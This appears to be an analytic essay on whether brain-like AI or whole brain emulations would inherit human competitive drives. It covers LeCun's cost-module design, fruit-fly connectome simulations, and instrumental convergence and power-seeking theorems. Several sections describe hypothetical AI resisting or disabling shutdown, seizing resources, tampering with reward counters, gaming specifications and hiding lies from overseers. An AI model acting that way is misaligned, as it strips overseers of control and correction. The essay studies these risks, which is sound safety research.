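Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that the cortex has no goals of its own, and says that Hawkins's writings helped push him towards his two-part model. They disagree about whether the cortex's lack of goals makes brain-like AI safe. Hawkins expects intelligent machines to do useful work, such as building a settlement on Mars, and remarks that nobody would want to find the robots there lying around in the sunlight. To keep them at work, someone has to attach a source of motivation to the artificial cortex. Byrnes writes, "A cortex by itself was never the plan!" Whether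 the complete machine is safe depends on how that source of motivation is designed, and Hawkins says little about this.

Byrnes also finds an inconsistency in the book. Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values. Elsewhere he identifies "us" with that model and says we are trapped in a body that an ignorant old brain largely controls, while we use our intelligence to imagine a better future. But a model without values could not prefer a better future to a worse one. Byrnes thinks that both admirable and shameful motives ultimately come from the steering subsystem. If so, a designer who removes the whole subsystem to eliminate greed will also remove the sources of human curiosity and kindness.

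Perhaps a designer could avoid the problem by building an artificial cortex that only answers questions. In *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, a discussion on the forum of Hawkins's company Numenta, one contributor imagined asking such a system whether it would rain next month. The person asking would supply all the motivation. Another contributor replied that an answer is also a motor output, and that he found it hard to imagine what would make a system choose one output over another without some drive.

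That reply goes a little too far. A language model that has learned only to predict text can answer by choosing a likely next word, without any reward for the effects of its answers. But Hawkins's own theory makes it hard to build an artificial cortex that only predicts. He says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that brains learn through movement, as when someone gets to know a new house by walking from room to room and opening the doors. Choosing the next door at random might work in a small flat, but that method would fail in a city. An artificial cortex that learns by exploring therefore needs a way to favor some movements over others, which is a simple reward function.

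Byrnes suspects that hard thinking needs reward as well, because a thinker has to learn when to break a problem down and when to give up on a dead end. So a learner that acts, and perhaps one that only thinks, would need some reward function, but it wouldn't have to be the human one.

### Three categories of drive

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem into three categories.

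| Category | Examples | Does Byrnes expect it in future AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity; paying attention to people, language and technology | Yes |
| B. Human but optional | Sympathy, guilt, status, jealousy, hunger, disgust, fear of spiders | Only if researchers work out how these drives operate and persuade developers to include them |
| C. Invented by the programmer | Raising a bank balance; inventing a better solar cell | Yes, by default |

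Copying the brain's intelligence would bring rivalry with it only if competitive drives belonged in category A. Byrnes puts all the social drives in category B, including those behind status and jealousy. His main evidence is that people with very different social drives can all be intelligent. He has known high-functioning sociopaths who understood science and carried out elaborate plans. He also mentions people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions.

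Sociopaths show that a person can be intelligent without much guilt or sympathy, but they are weak evidence on rivalry because a sociopath may be fiercely competitive. SM is better evidence, though she is only one person. Dayu Lin's mice also help a little, since many males would not work for a chance to attack, although mice of their kind learn readily when the reward is water. None of this proves that a mind could develop normally without any social drives, and David Jilk and his colleagues claim that social drives are necessary for cognitive growth.

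Byrnes expects the first brain-like AIs to have thoroughly non-human motives because of researchers' incentives. Researchers win jobs, grants and prestige by building capable systems, and he thinks the quickest way to build one is to reverse-engineer the learning subsystem and add whatever category A requires. Nobody knows how the brain produces sympathy or generosity, and researchers can get impressive results without finding out.

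Category C drives, by contrast, are easy to write. A programmer who wants an AI to increase a bank balance will reward it for doing so. Byrnes thinks this would work until the AI was competent enough to find unintended ways of raising the balance, such as borrowing money or hacking the bank's website.

Byrnes's forecast is about what people will do, and the evidence for it is mixed. Astera's research questions don't ask which rewards an agent should have, which is the neglect Byrnes describes. Zeng and colleagues, however, plan to include empathy. The forecast seems most likely to hold for groups that care mainly about capability.

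A motive that doesn't come from a brain can still be competitive. Suppose a company rewards its AI for market share, a/(a + b), where a is the company's sales and b is its rivals' sales. If a is 40 and b is 60, the share is 40%. If the rivals' sales drop to 20, the share rises to about 67%, even though the company has sold nothing extra. The AI therefore gains directly from the rivals' losses, as the orchard robot did when its reward was F − G.

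### LeCun's slot for drives

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) shows how a designer might choose a machine's drives one by one. It describes a machine with six modules, some of which LeCun compares to parts of the brain. A perception module estimates the present state of the world. An actor proposes a series of actions, and a world model predicts where they would lead. A cost module rates the predicted results, and the actor adjusts its proposal to lower the cost. The machine carries out the first action and begins again. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a "configurator", which prepares the rest for the task at hand.

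The drives are in the cost module. It produces a single number for the machine's "discomfort", which the machine tries to keep low over the long run, so it is like a reward with the sign reversed. For a situation s, the total is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

IC is the intrinsic cost, which measures discomfort now. TC is the trainable critic, which learns from stored experience to predict future discomfort. The intrinsic cost is itself a weighted sum,

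IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s),

in which each term stands for one drive and each u is the weight on that drive.

Suppose an orchard robot built this way has two drives, which make a low battery and the pain of people nearby unpleasant. Its battery is almost flat, so the battery term is 8 and the pain term is 0. The world model predicts that shoving a farm worker aside to reach the charger would lower the battery term to 1 and raise the pain term to 5. If both weights are 1, shoving reduces the total from 8 to 6, so the robot shoves. If the weight on human pain is 2, shoving would raise the total to 11, so the robot waits. In both cases it only wants to recharge and has no interest in defeating the worker.

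To make the robot competitive, its builder would have to add another term, such as a cost that rises with the amount of fruit in another robot's basket. LeCun's suggestions include pain, hunger, instinctive fears, curiosity, having an effect on the world, enjoying human company and praise, and empathy, but not beating or outranking someone. In theory, a designer can copy much from the brain without including a drive to compete.

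The design is still a sketch. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), which presented the idea a few months before the paper, acknowledges that the details of several modules remain open, including how to train the critic. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes objects that LeCun describes the drives in a few vague phrases and gives no detailed argument that they would make a machine kind or controllable. He thinks nobody yet knows how to code the drives for kindness. However, the inheritance question is mainly about leaving drives out, which is much easier than putting them in.

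LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside interference can make the machine drift towards bad behaviour. This is relevant to step 4 of the five-step argument, that a self-learning system would keep or strengthen its competitive motivation. If an immutable intrinsic cost has no built-in term that rewards a rival's loss, learning can't add one.

The weights on the terms are less secure, because LeCun lets the configurator change them while the machine is working so that it can concentrate on different sub-goals at different times. In the orchard example, lowering one weight from 2 to 1 made a patient robot shove someone. A careful builder would probably want to fix the weight on human pain as well as the drive itself.

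The paper is also in slight tension with the 2019 article, in which Zador and LeCun argued that AI has no need to evolve a survival instinct. A robot with built-in hunger, pain and fear of danger has something very like that instinct, and designers have good reasons to include it, because it protects an expensive machine. The two positions are compatible, since both leave the choice of drives to engineers. But engineers may often choose to install the instinct whose absence was meant to reassure readers.

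### Is curiosity competitive?

Curiosity is the drive with the strongest claim to be necessary for learning. Byrnes points to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to do a great deal before scoring any points. Programs that learned only from the score got almost nowhere, and researchers made progress by rewarding exploration for its own sake. One common method is to reward a system whenever its prediction turns out wrong:

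r = |what happened − what the model predicted|.

The formula does not include anyone else's success or failure. A curious robot in the orchard might well tip over another robot's basket to find out what happens. After a few tries, it can predict that the fruit will roll out, so the reward disappears. A robot with the reward F − G would keep tipping baskets as long as they held fruit.

LeCun's suggestion that machines should enjoy having an observable effect on the world deserves more caution. A robot with this drive might get as much reward from wrecking a fence as from mending it, and people who tried to restrain it would reduce its reward. The drive isn't competitive in the sense used here, because the robot doesn't gain from anyone's defeat. But of the drives LeCun proposes as aids to learning, this one comes closest to a desire for power.

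Byrnes thinks a mind also needs help directing its curiosity, or it might spend its time looking for patterns in clouds. Human newborns seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces and speech. A similar mechanism would make an AI interested in people without determining whether it wanted to help or outdo them.

Curiosity can still lead to conflict in another way. In his critique of LeCun, Byrnes argues that a curious AI that expects people to give it too little novelty has a reason to take control of its situation, just as an AI driven to recharge has a reason to take control of its charger. This is instrumental convergence, which applies whether or not a goal comes from a brain. Byrnes doubts that removing curiosity is practical, at least early in training. Later, an AI that already knows a lot may seek new information simply because it is useful, so its builders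 could probably switch the curiosity drive off.

Nothing on Byrnes's list of necessary drives is competitive, but he says himself that the list may be incomplete.

### Which version of the claim survives?

An AI that copies the brain's way of learning and acts in the world needs some drives, but it does not automatically inherit the brain's. It would have a competitive drive if its builders copied the circuits that produce one or gave it a reward, such as market share, that rises when someone else loses.

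Copying the cortex could still make the AI more persistent, if the prefrontal circuit helped the winning mice by making them persistent. The AI would then try harder to get whatever its reward function favoured, including victory if someone had made that rewarding.

This conclusion assumes that builders know which circuits supply which drives. A group that wanted human sympathy without human rivalry would have to distinguish the circuits for each in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which nobody can yet do. Copying all the circuits would avoid the need to understand them, but it would also copy the competitive drives.

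## What comes along when a whole brain is copied?

Whole brain emulation is the clearest case of inheritance, because builders would copy the drives along with everything else. It is less clear how accurate the copy must be to preserve a drive, or whether the person's motives would stay the same once the copy ran on a computer.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would remember the event or report that it had no such memory. The diary model might similarly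 write jealous remarks about a colleague without having any of the mechanisms that made the writer jealous.

### What each step has to preserve

Researchers would record the activity of the living brain, because anatomy alone doesn't show how strongly each neuron reacts. After the subject died, they would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software would then trace each neuron from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes. This would produce a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. Programmers would turn the diagram into a running model and attach it to a real or simulated body.

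A scan can preserve a competitive drive only if it includes the hypothalamus and brainstem as well as the cortex. It also has to capture chemistry. Electron microscopes show little about a neuron's receptors and ion channels, which affect how easily it fires. Two people with nearly identical wiring might differ in temper because their neurons respond differently to the same hormone. Zanichelli and colleagues see promise in expansion microscopy, which keeps molecular labels in place while swelling the tissue enough for a light microscope to resolve its synapses.

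Mistakes in reconstruction can reverse what a circuit does. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in the fruit fly. Software predicted each neuron's chemical transmitter from images of the nervous system, and its prediction was wrong for a neuron called APL. In a living fly, APL inhibits the cells that respond to smells, so that only a few respond at a time. As a result of the error, APL excites those cells in the model. A similar mistake in a human emulation could make a circuit that normally restrains anger increase it instead.

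The running model also needs signals from the rest of the body. An emulation has no glands, so programmers would have to simulate them or choose hormone levels themselves. Setting the level of a stress hormone might determine part of the copy's temperament. The connections must also be able to change, or the copy couldn't form new grudges or get over old ones.

Current technology is far from copying a whole brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, most models still leave out neuromodulation, and sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals involved. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain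 simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

### A fruit fly's brain in software

The nearest thing to a test comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult fly's brain into a working model of 127,400 neurons. Every neuron follows the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

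T · dv/dt = g − (v − v₀).

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds, and g is the input from other neurons. When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each excitatory synapse it has onto the neuron, or falls by the same amount for each inhibitory one, and then fades within milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a signal at the same moment. The 0.275 millivolts per synapse was the model's only free parameter. The other values came from the connectome, predicted transmitters and earlier measurements.

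The team then stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run with the real wiring, but in one run out of 100 when the team shuffled the connection strengths.

They also compared the model with living flies. Out of 106 types of neuron in the feeding region, the model predicted that 11 would trigger MN9. When the researchers switched on each type with light in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis for 10 of those 11 types and for 4 of the other 95. For grooming, the researchers stimulated touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, and the model identified the main neurons that earlier experiments had linked to antennal grooming. Across 164 predictions, 91% agreed with experiments. Excluding the 106-type comparison, where the correct prediction was usually no response, 84% agreed.

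The model reproduces much of the fly's feeding reflex, but not the hunger that makes a fly want to eat. In a living fly, hunger changes how the sugar-sensing neurons respond, so the same drop of sugar has different effects before and after a meal. Shiu and colleagues left out internal states and long-range neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act far from the cell that releases them. One of the model's failures suggests that this matters. It predicted that a cell type called Usnea was not needed for feeding, but silencing Usnea in real flies reduced feeding. Feeding also fell when the researchers disrupted, only in Usnea, a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, so Usnea probably works through chemical signals that the wiring diagram doesn't show.

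### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body. The virtual fly followed taste cues towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim, but Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited result. The team used the activity of only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and chose by hand how that activity should affect movement. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The fly's vision had so little influence on its behaviour that Eon calls it "decorative". Learning, hormonal changes and internal state were largely missing.

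A lifelike walk can be very weak evidence about the brain behind it. *The cyborg fly* (2026) mentions a critique that even a worm's connectome can steer a fly's body if a trained program translates its signals. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) makes a similar complaint about a wave of online videos that followed the release of a male fly's connectome, and writes that "we have not uploaded flies." One video shows a virtual fly playing a rhythm game, but its maker said the fly had learned a single track, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw.

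Minnick and colleagues, who work independently of Eon, provide a better check. (Philip Shiu, first author of the 2024 study, is on Eon's team and also co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation.) They used the brain and nerve cord of a different fly, with 172,433 neurons, kept Shiu's parameters and did no training. Sugar again made MN9 fire, and bitter tastes again suppressed it. But only seven of 15 pathways with known roles met the criteria the team had written down beforehand.

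In a simulated body, this network reached 95% of 32 odour sources. A network in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners reached 18%, so the wiring matters. The researchers had to write fixed rules to connect the network to the body, and they had to cut one class of synapse to 15% of its strength to get a realistic response to smells. When they weakened certain synapses controlled by dopamine neurons, the fly turned away from an odour it had previously approached.

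A second group has reproduced the basic taste result on another fly's wiring, but neither group gave its simulated fly a rival. Male fruit flies fight over food and mates, and researchers now have connectomes of the whole central nervous system for both sexes. They could simulate two males beside one piece of food. If the males didn't fight, the chemistry missing from the simulation would explain that as well as anything else.

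### Would the copy of a decent person stay decent?

If the copying works, its appeal for safety is that people already know a great deal about human motives and could choose whom to scan. A volunteer might have held power for years and given it up willingly, a record that no AI with an invented reward function would have. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* discusses the hope that emulations could multiply trusted human thinking at a critical time. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a true emulation would in a sense be "aligned or mostly-aligned" AI.

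The volunteer's record covers only human circumstances. If the emulation ran 100 times faster than a brain, an hour in the outside world would feel to it like more than four days. The essay warns that such a person would be very powerful and cut off from humanity. Someone who behaves well among equals may behave worse when nobody can keep up. Repeated victories could also change the emulation, if they strengthen the connections behind dominance in people as they seem to in mice. Programmers could prevent this by freezing the connections, but then the emulation couldn't learn.

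Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects copying to create pressure towards superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An employer could save a worker's state at its most alert, start a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Members of a superorganism would accept this deletion, while workers who wanted to live would resist it. Shulman draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that cheap copying would push wages down to the cost of running the hardware. At that point, a group with even a small advantage in productivity could outbid the others for computers.

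Shulman then imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. For ordinary people, attacking means a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would lose copies that it could replace, which is not much worse than the deletions it carries out every day. It therefore has less reason to avoid war, although no individual emulation has become more hostile. Modest human loyalty to one's own side would be enough to motivate an attack once copying had removed the fear of death that normally restrains it.

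The same techniques could also keep emulations decent. Shulman suggests testing copies in staged situations and resetting them to a saved state before their values drift. Two states that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, each including copies that one side trusts. Shulman also recommends selecting and testing the first emulations carefully, because later ones may descend from them. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, likewise treats emulation as a possible aid to building safe AI but not as a stable end state.

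All these safeguards assume that the right people control the files. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that openness would probably make emulation technology safer if computers can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. A thief with a copy of a kind person could run it a thousand times with different changes and keep whichever version was ruthless enough, so the volunteer's character would offer no protection. I expect a good copy of a decent person to start out decent, but the case that it would stay that way is much weaker.

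### Why a partial copy may be less safe

The Effective Altruism Forum essay objects mainly to what researchers would build on the way to an emulation. Its author thinks that solving nearly every problem in emulation would be very good, but that solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. Researchers will be able to copy some of what makes human brains powerful long before anyone can copy a whole person, and AI developers can use those parts.

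Researchers may also be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning. If they don't know how some neurons adjust their connections over several hours, they can train a substitute until the whole system performs well. But it is easier to find a substitute that works than to find out what a human brain does. The essay describes a hypothetical copy that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually becomes less like one as its non-human learning rules take effect. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a harmless mixture of this kind that already exists, a controller that uses the fly's connectome as its layout and learns to move a simulated body.

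The gaps in an unfinished copy would probably be largest in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where drives come from. The cortex is repetitive, so a good model of one piece may help with modelling the rest. This approach is less useful in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which have more specialised cell types and depend heavily on chemical signals. An unfinished copy could therefore think much like the original person but want different things.

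Suppose a man's urge to humiliate a rival has a strength of 5 and his guilt at the thought has a strength of 8, so he holds back. If a copy keeps the whole urge but only half the guilt, the urge outweighs the guilt 5 to 4 and the copy goes ahead. An error that halved the urge would make the copy gentler, but nothing guarantees that kind of error. Restraint may be especially easy to lose. Shiu's fly model did poorly on some inhibitory neurons. Its neurons are also silent until something excites them, so inhibition has nothing to suppress in a resting cell. A model built this way could not reproduce the drop below resting activity that Lin's team saw in hypothalamic cells when a male mouse met a female.

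Deliberate changes carry a similar risk. Shulman expects that most alterations to an emulation's brain would leave it impaired or mentally ill, while a few would make it more productive. Owners facing strong competition might adopt a productive change even if it also made the emulation's values less predictable.

Not everyone accepts the essay's forecast, and its author admits to not being a neuroscience expert and to having formed these opinions recently. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Koene and Sandberg expect emulation research to help AI developers less than one might fear, because copying a brain doesn't require understanding its algorithms. Their argument is a better answer to the worry that emulation research would speed up AI than to the worry about what an unfinished copy would want.

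Checking a finished copy would also be hard. The scan destroys the brain, so researchers couldn't put the emulation and the living person in the same situation and compare what they do. They would have to rely on recordings and behaviour from before the person's death. Zanichelli and colleagues want to develop the methods first in worms, zebrafish and flies, where researchers can measure far more of the nervous system.

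## Would a self-learning AI compete even if no competitive drive were copied?

Even an AI with no wish to beat anyone could come into conflict with people over resources or over being switched off. Steven Byrnes thinks this is especially likely with a brain-like AI.

### Wanting the means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because it can't win games while it is off and can search more moves with more computers. In a talk about the paper, published as Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

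Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In this report's terms, they are instrumental goals rather than drives. The chess robot would ignore other people's computers if they stopped being useful, and might rent them if that were easier than stealing them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in general form in *The superintelligent will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, gaining resources, becoming more capable and keeping their present goals. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If both are true, even a very capable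 machine with a trivial final goal could pursue these intermediate goals.

The philosophy paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes one item on the list, arguing that a rational agent has no general reason to preserve its goals. On this view, an orchard robot that stops wanting fruit can't be neglecting that goal, because it no longer has it. This may be right about what counts as irrational. But while a robot still wants fruit and chooses actions by their predicted harvest, it will give a low score to letting someone convert it to mow lawns. The objection also doesn't affect the case for seeking survival and resources.

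### Why having more options usually pays

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of the thesis mathematically. It fixes an environment and works out which actions would be best under most of the reward functions an agent could have, rather than starting from what a particular agent wants.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single final state, in which the robot is off. The right path leads to three doors, each with a different final state behind it. Each of the four final states gets a reward drawn independently at random from the same continuous range, and the robot knows all four rewards before it chooses. Each state has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward. Three of them are on the right, so going right is best with probability 3/4. With 99 doors, it would be best with probability 99/100.

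The argument also works without random draws. The fixed rewards 9, 6, 4 and 1 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The 9 falls on the left in six of these and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments with the right kind of symmetry. If the long-run outcomes on one side include a copy of those on the other, then for any set of rewards, at least as many arrangements favour the side with more outcomes as favour the other.

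They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the value of the best plan starting in state s. R(s) is the reward for already being there, which the agent can't affect. E means the average over reward functions. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. If the rewards at the fork are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The room with three doors has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

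Shutdown usually leads to one state that the agent cannot leave. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward therefore does best by avoiding shutdown under most reward functions in many environments. In Turner and colleagues' example, the video game *Pac-Man*, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Avoiding the ghosts is best under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

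The theorem assumes that agents act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner's team concede that learned behaviour in complicated environments is rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the work to a range of imperfect decision-makers, including some that learn. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the room at the fork had a random reward of its own, a robot that cared only about its next step would go right just half the time.

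A result about most reward functions also may not apply to the one a company chooses, because engineers don't pick rewards at random. A careful engineer could look for one of the six arrangements that send the robot left. The best choice also doesn't always lead to the state with more power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small environment in which going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, but north is the best choice with a probability of only 1/3.

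The theorem's biggest gap on the question of competition is that it does not cover rivals. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power from someone else. An agent can keep its options open in an empty world, but conflict also requires people who need the same limited things or who control the off switch.

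### Byrnes's "ruthless sociopath"

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes predicts that a brain-like artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its goals, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. He thinks this will happen unless someone invents techniques that don't yet exist. The essay is a dialogue with an imaginary optimist, who points out that almost no humans or language models behave like this.

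Byrnes argues that an AI could not build up a company over several years, or invent a new scientific paradigm, by choosing its actions at random. He thinks there are only two realistic ways it could find the rare actions that work. It could imitate people, by predicting what a skilled human would do and then doing it. Or it could be a consequentialist agent, which has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them.

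He argues that a brain-like AI would have to be a consequentialist, because brains can't learn by imitation the way language models do. A language model that has predicted the next word can output that word. A child who predicts what her mother will say has predicted only sounds, and she still has to learn by trying which commands to send to her own larynx. Brains get their abilities from reinforcement learning and from planning with a model of the world, and engineers design both kinds of algorithm to find whatever actions score best.

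Such a search can turn a harmless-sounding goal into a dangerous one, and Byrnes calls these algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". Suppose an AI receives reward when its owner is happy. Improving the owner's life would raise the reward, but forcibly drugging them might raise it more reliably. Similarly, if people penalise the AI for the lies they catch, it can learn to avoid getting caught.

He cites the experience of people who built such systems before language models became dominant in the field. In one example from a 2020 DeepMind post on what it calls specification gaming, a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over, which raised that face without any stacking. This is good evidence that reinforcement learners exploit badly written rewards, but weaker evidence that they would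 be ruthless towards people, since there was nobody in the simulation to harm.

Humans seem to be a counterexample to Byrnes's argument, because on his account they learn in the same way and most of them are not sociopaths. He answers that evolution gave people social instincts, which nobody yet knows how to build into a machine. His conclusion therefore concerns an AI that learns the way the brain does but lacks its social drives, and whose other motives are all about outcomes. It does not cover an inherited wish to win.

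Byrnes thinks today's language models avoid this default because they get most of their abilities by imitating human text, written mostly by people who weren't ruthless. He doesn't expect that to last. He thinks that if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge and another kind of AI will overtake them. Otherwise, he expects someone to modify them to make full use of consequentialism.

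To explain why, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented writing, science and industry without outside training data. To match them, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that if they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up. They would have to select ideas by whether they worked, and after enough centuries this selection would shape them more than the human text they started with.

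A commenter objected that people invent things without becoming ruthless, so perhaps an AI could imitate the human process of invention, social instincts included. The commenter also pointed out that reinforcement learning is a growing share of language model training, and that this could produce consequentialists with roughly human goals. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate someone before or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate how the person changes during that month, at least not in a way that carries over to unfamiliar topics.

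This empirical claim is probably the least secure part of Byrnes's argument. Language models have recently done well on unsolved mathematical problems, which could mean that imitation takes them further than he expects. Their success could also come from the added reinforcement learning, which would fit the second half of his prediction.

### Learning from experience instead of people

Some prominent researchers want to move AI in the direction that worries Byrnes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that AI has already learned much of what it can from human data. They say future agents should learn continuously over long periods by acting in the world and observing the results. The agents' rewards should come mainly from the measured consequences of their actions and less from people's judgement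 of those actions in advance.

In one example, a user asks for help getting fitter, and the reward function combines his heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. The user's satisfaction is a higher-level signal that adjusts how these measurements count toward the reward.

Byrnes has argued in a separate post that this proposal, like LeCun's, has an unsolved alignment problem, and his reasoning applies here. Suppose the agent gets one point for every thousand steps on the user's counter. Persuading the user to take a walk might add three points a day, but altering the number stored in the counter could add any amount. The agent wouldn't need hostility or a competitive drive to tamper with the counter, or to stop a technician from securing it.

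Silver and Sutton discuss this danger. They suggest that if an agent told to make paperclips began to cause concern, the system could change its reward before the agent used up the earth's resources. They also expect the slow pace of physical experiments to act as a brake. Adjusting the reward should work well for mistakes that people notice, such as a step counter that shows a million steps. But a user who had walked 9,000 steps would probably be pleased to see 14,000 and wouldn't complain.

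### Would anyone build it without brakes?

Yann LeCun answers these worries by arguing that only very foolish engineers would build such a machine without safeguards. He defended this view in an online discussion in September 2019, after he and Anthony Zador published their article on the Terminator. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion.

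Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone nearby might switch it off, but the robot can press a button that disables her first. Say the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she will switch the robot off. Leaving her alone is then worth 0.999 points on average, and disabling her is worth 1, so the optimal robot presses the button. Russell's point was that it does so even though nobody gave it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

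LeCun replied that designers would add terms to the objective to prevent this. In the example, a penalty of 0.01 for disabling a person is enough, because pressing the button is then worth only 0.99. But if the chance of her switching the robot off rises to 5%, leaving her alone is worth 0.95 and the robot presses the button again. A sensible engineer would choose a far larger penalty, which would protect her from the button, but the robot might still lock the kitchen door. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

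LeCun also replied that the robot loses its reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee. He said engineers can add new terms to the objective when something goes wrong, which is much easier than changing a person's character, and that a specialised machine built to stop a rogue one would win if it had similar computing power. He argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would seek dominance.

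The reply about coffee is correct for a single errand, but it helps less with an AI that manages a power station or learns from one endless stream of experience. Changing the objective works only if the machine does not prevent it. The orangutan may have little to gain from dominance. A chess program tries to control the centre of the board only as a means to winning, but it pursues that goal as hard as any other.

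The participants came closest to real evidence when they discussed Facebook, where LeCun worked. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He took this as proof that people can correct a bad objective. Russell replied that it proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system connected to billions of people. Both were right, since Facebook's engineers made the mistake that LeCun considered very unlikely, but could fix it because the software did not interfere.

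Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Alexander Turner (writing as TurnTrout) later complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody had asked the right question, which was how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given a particular environment and the debaters' beliefs about the AI's objective.

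The philosopher Maarten Boudry offers a newer version of LeCun's reply in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* (2026). He thinks the instrumental convergence argument treats a machine's goals like an animal's, which persist in every situation because evolution made survival a condition of everything else. A chess program tries to win, yet it doesn't resist when someone unplugs it just before checkmate. Designers can make every goal conditional, so that the AI pursues it only while running and always subject to further instructions. They could also set the AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

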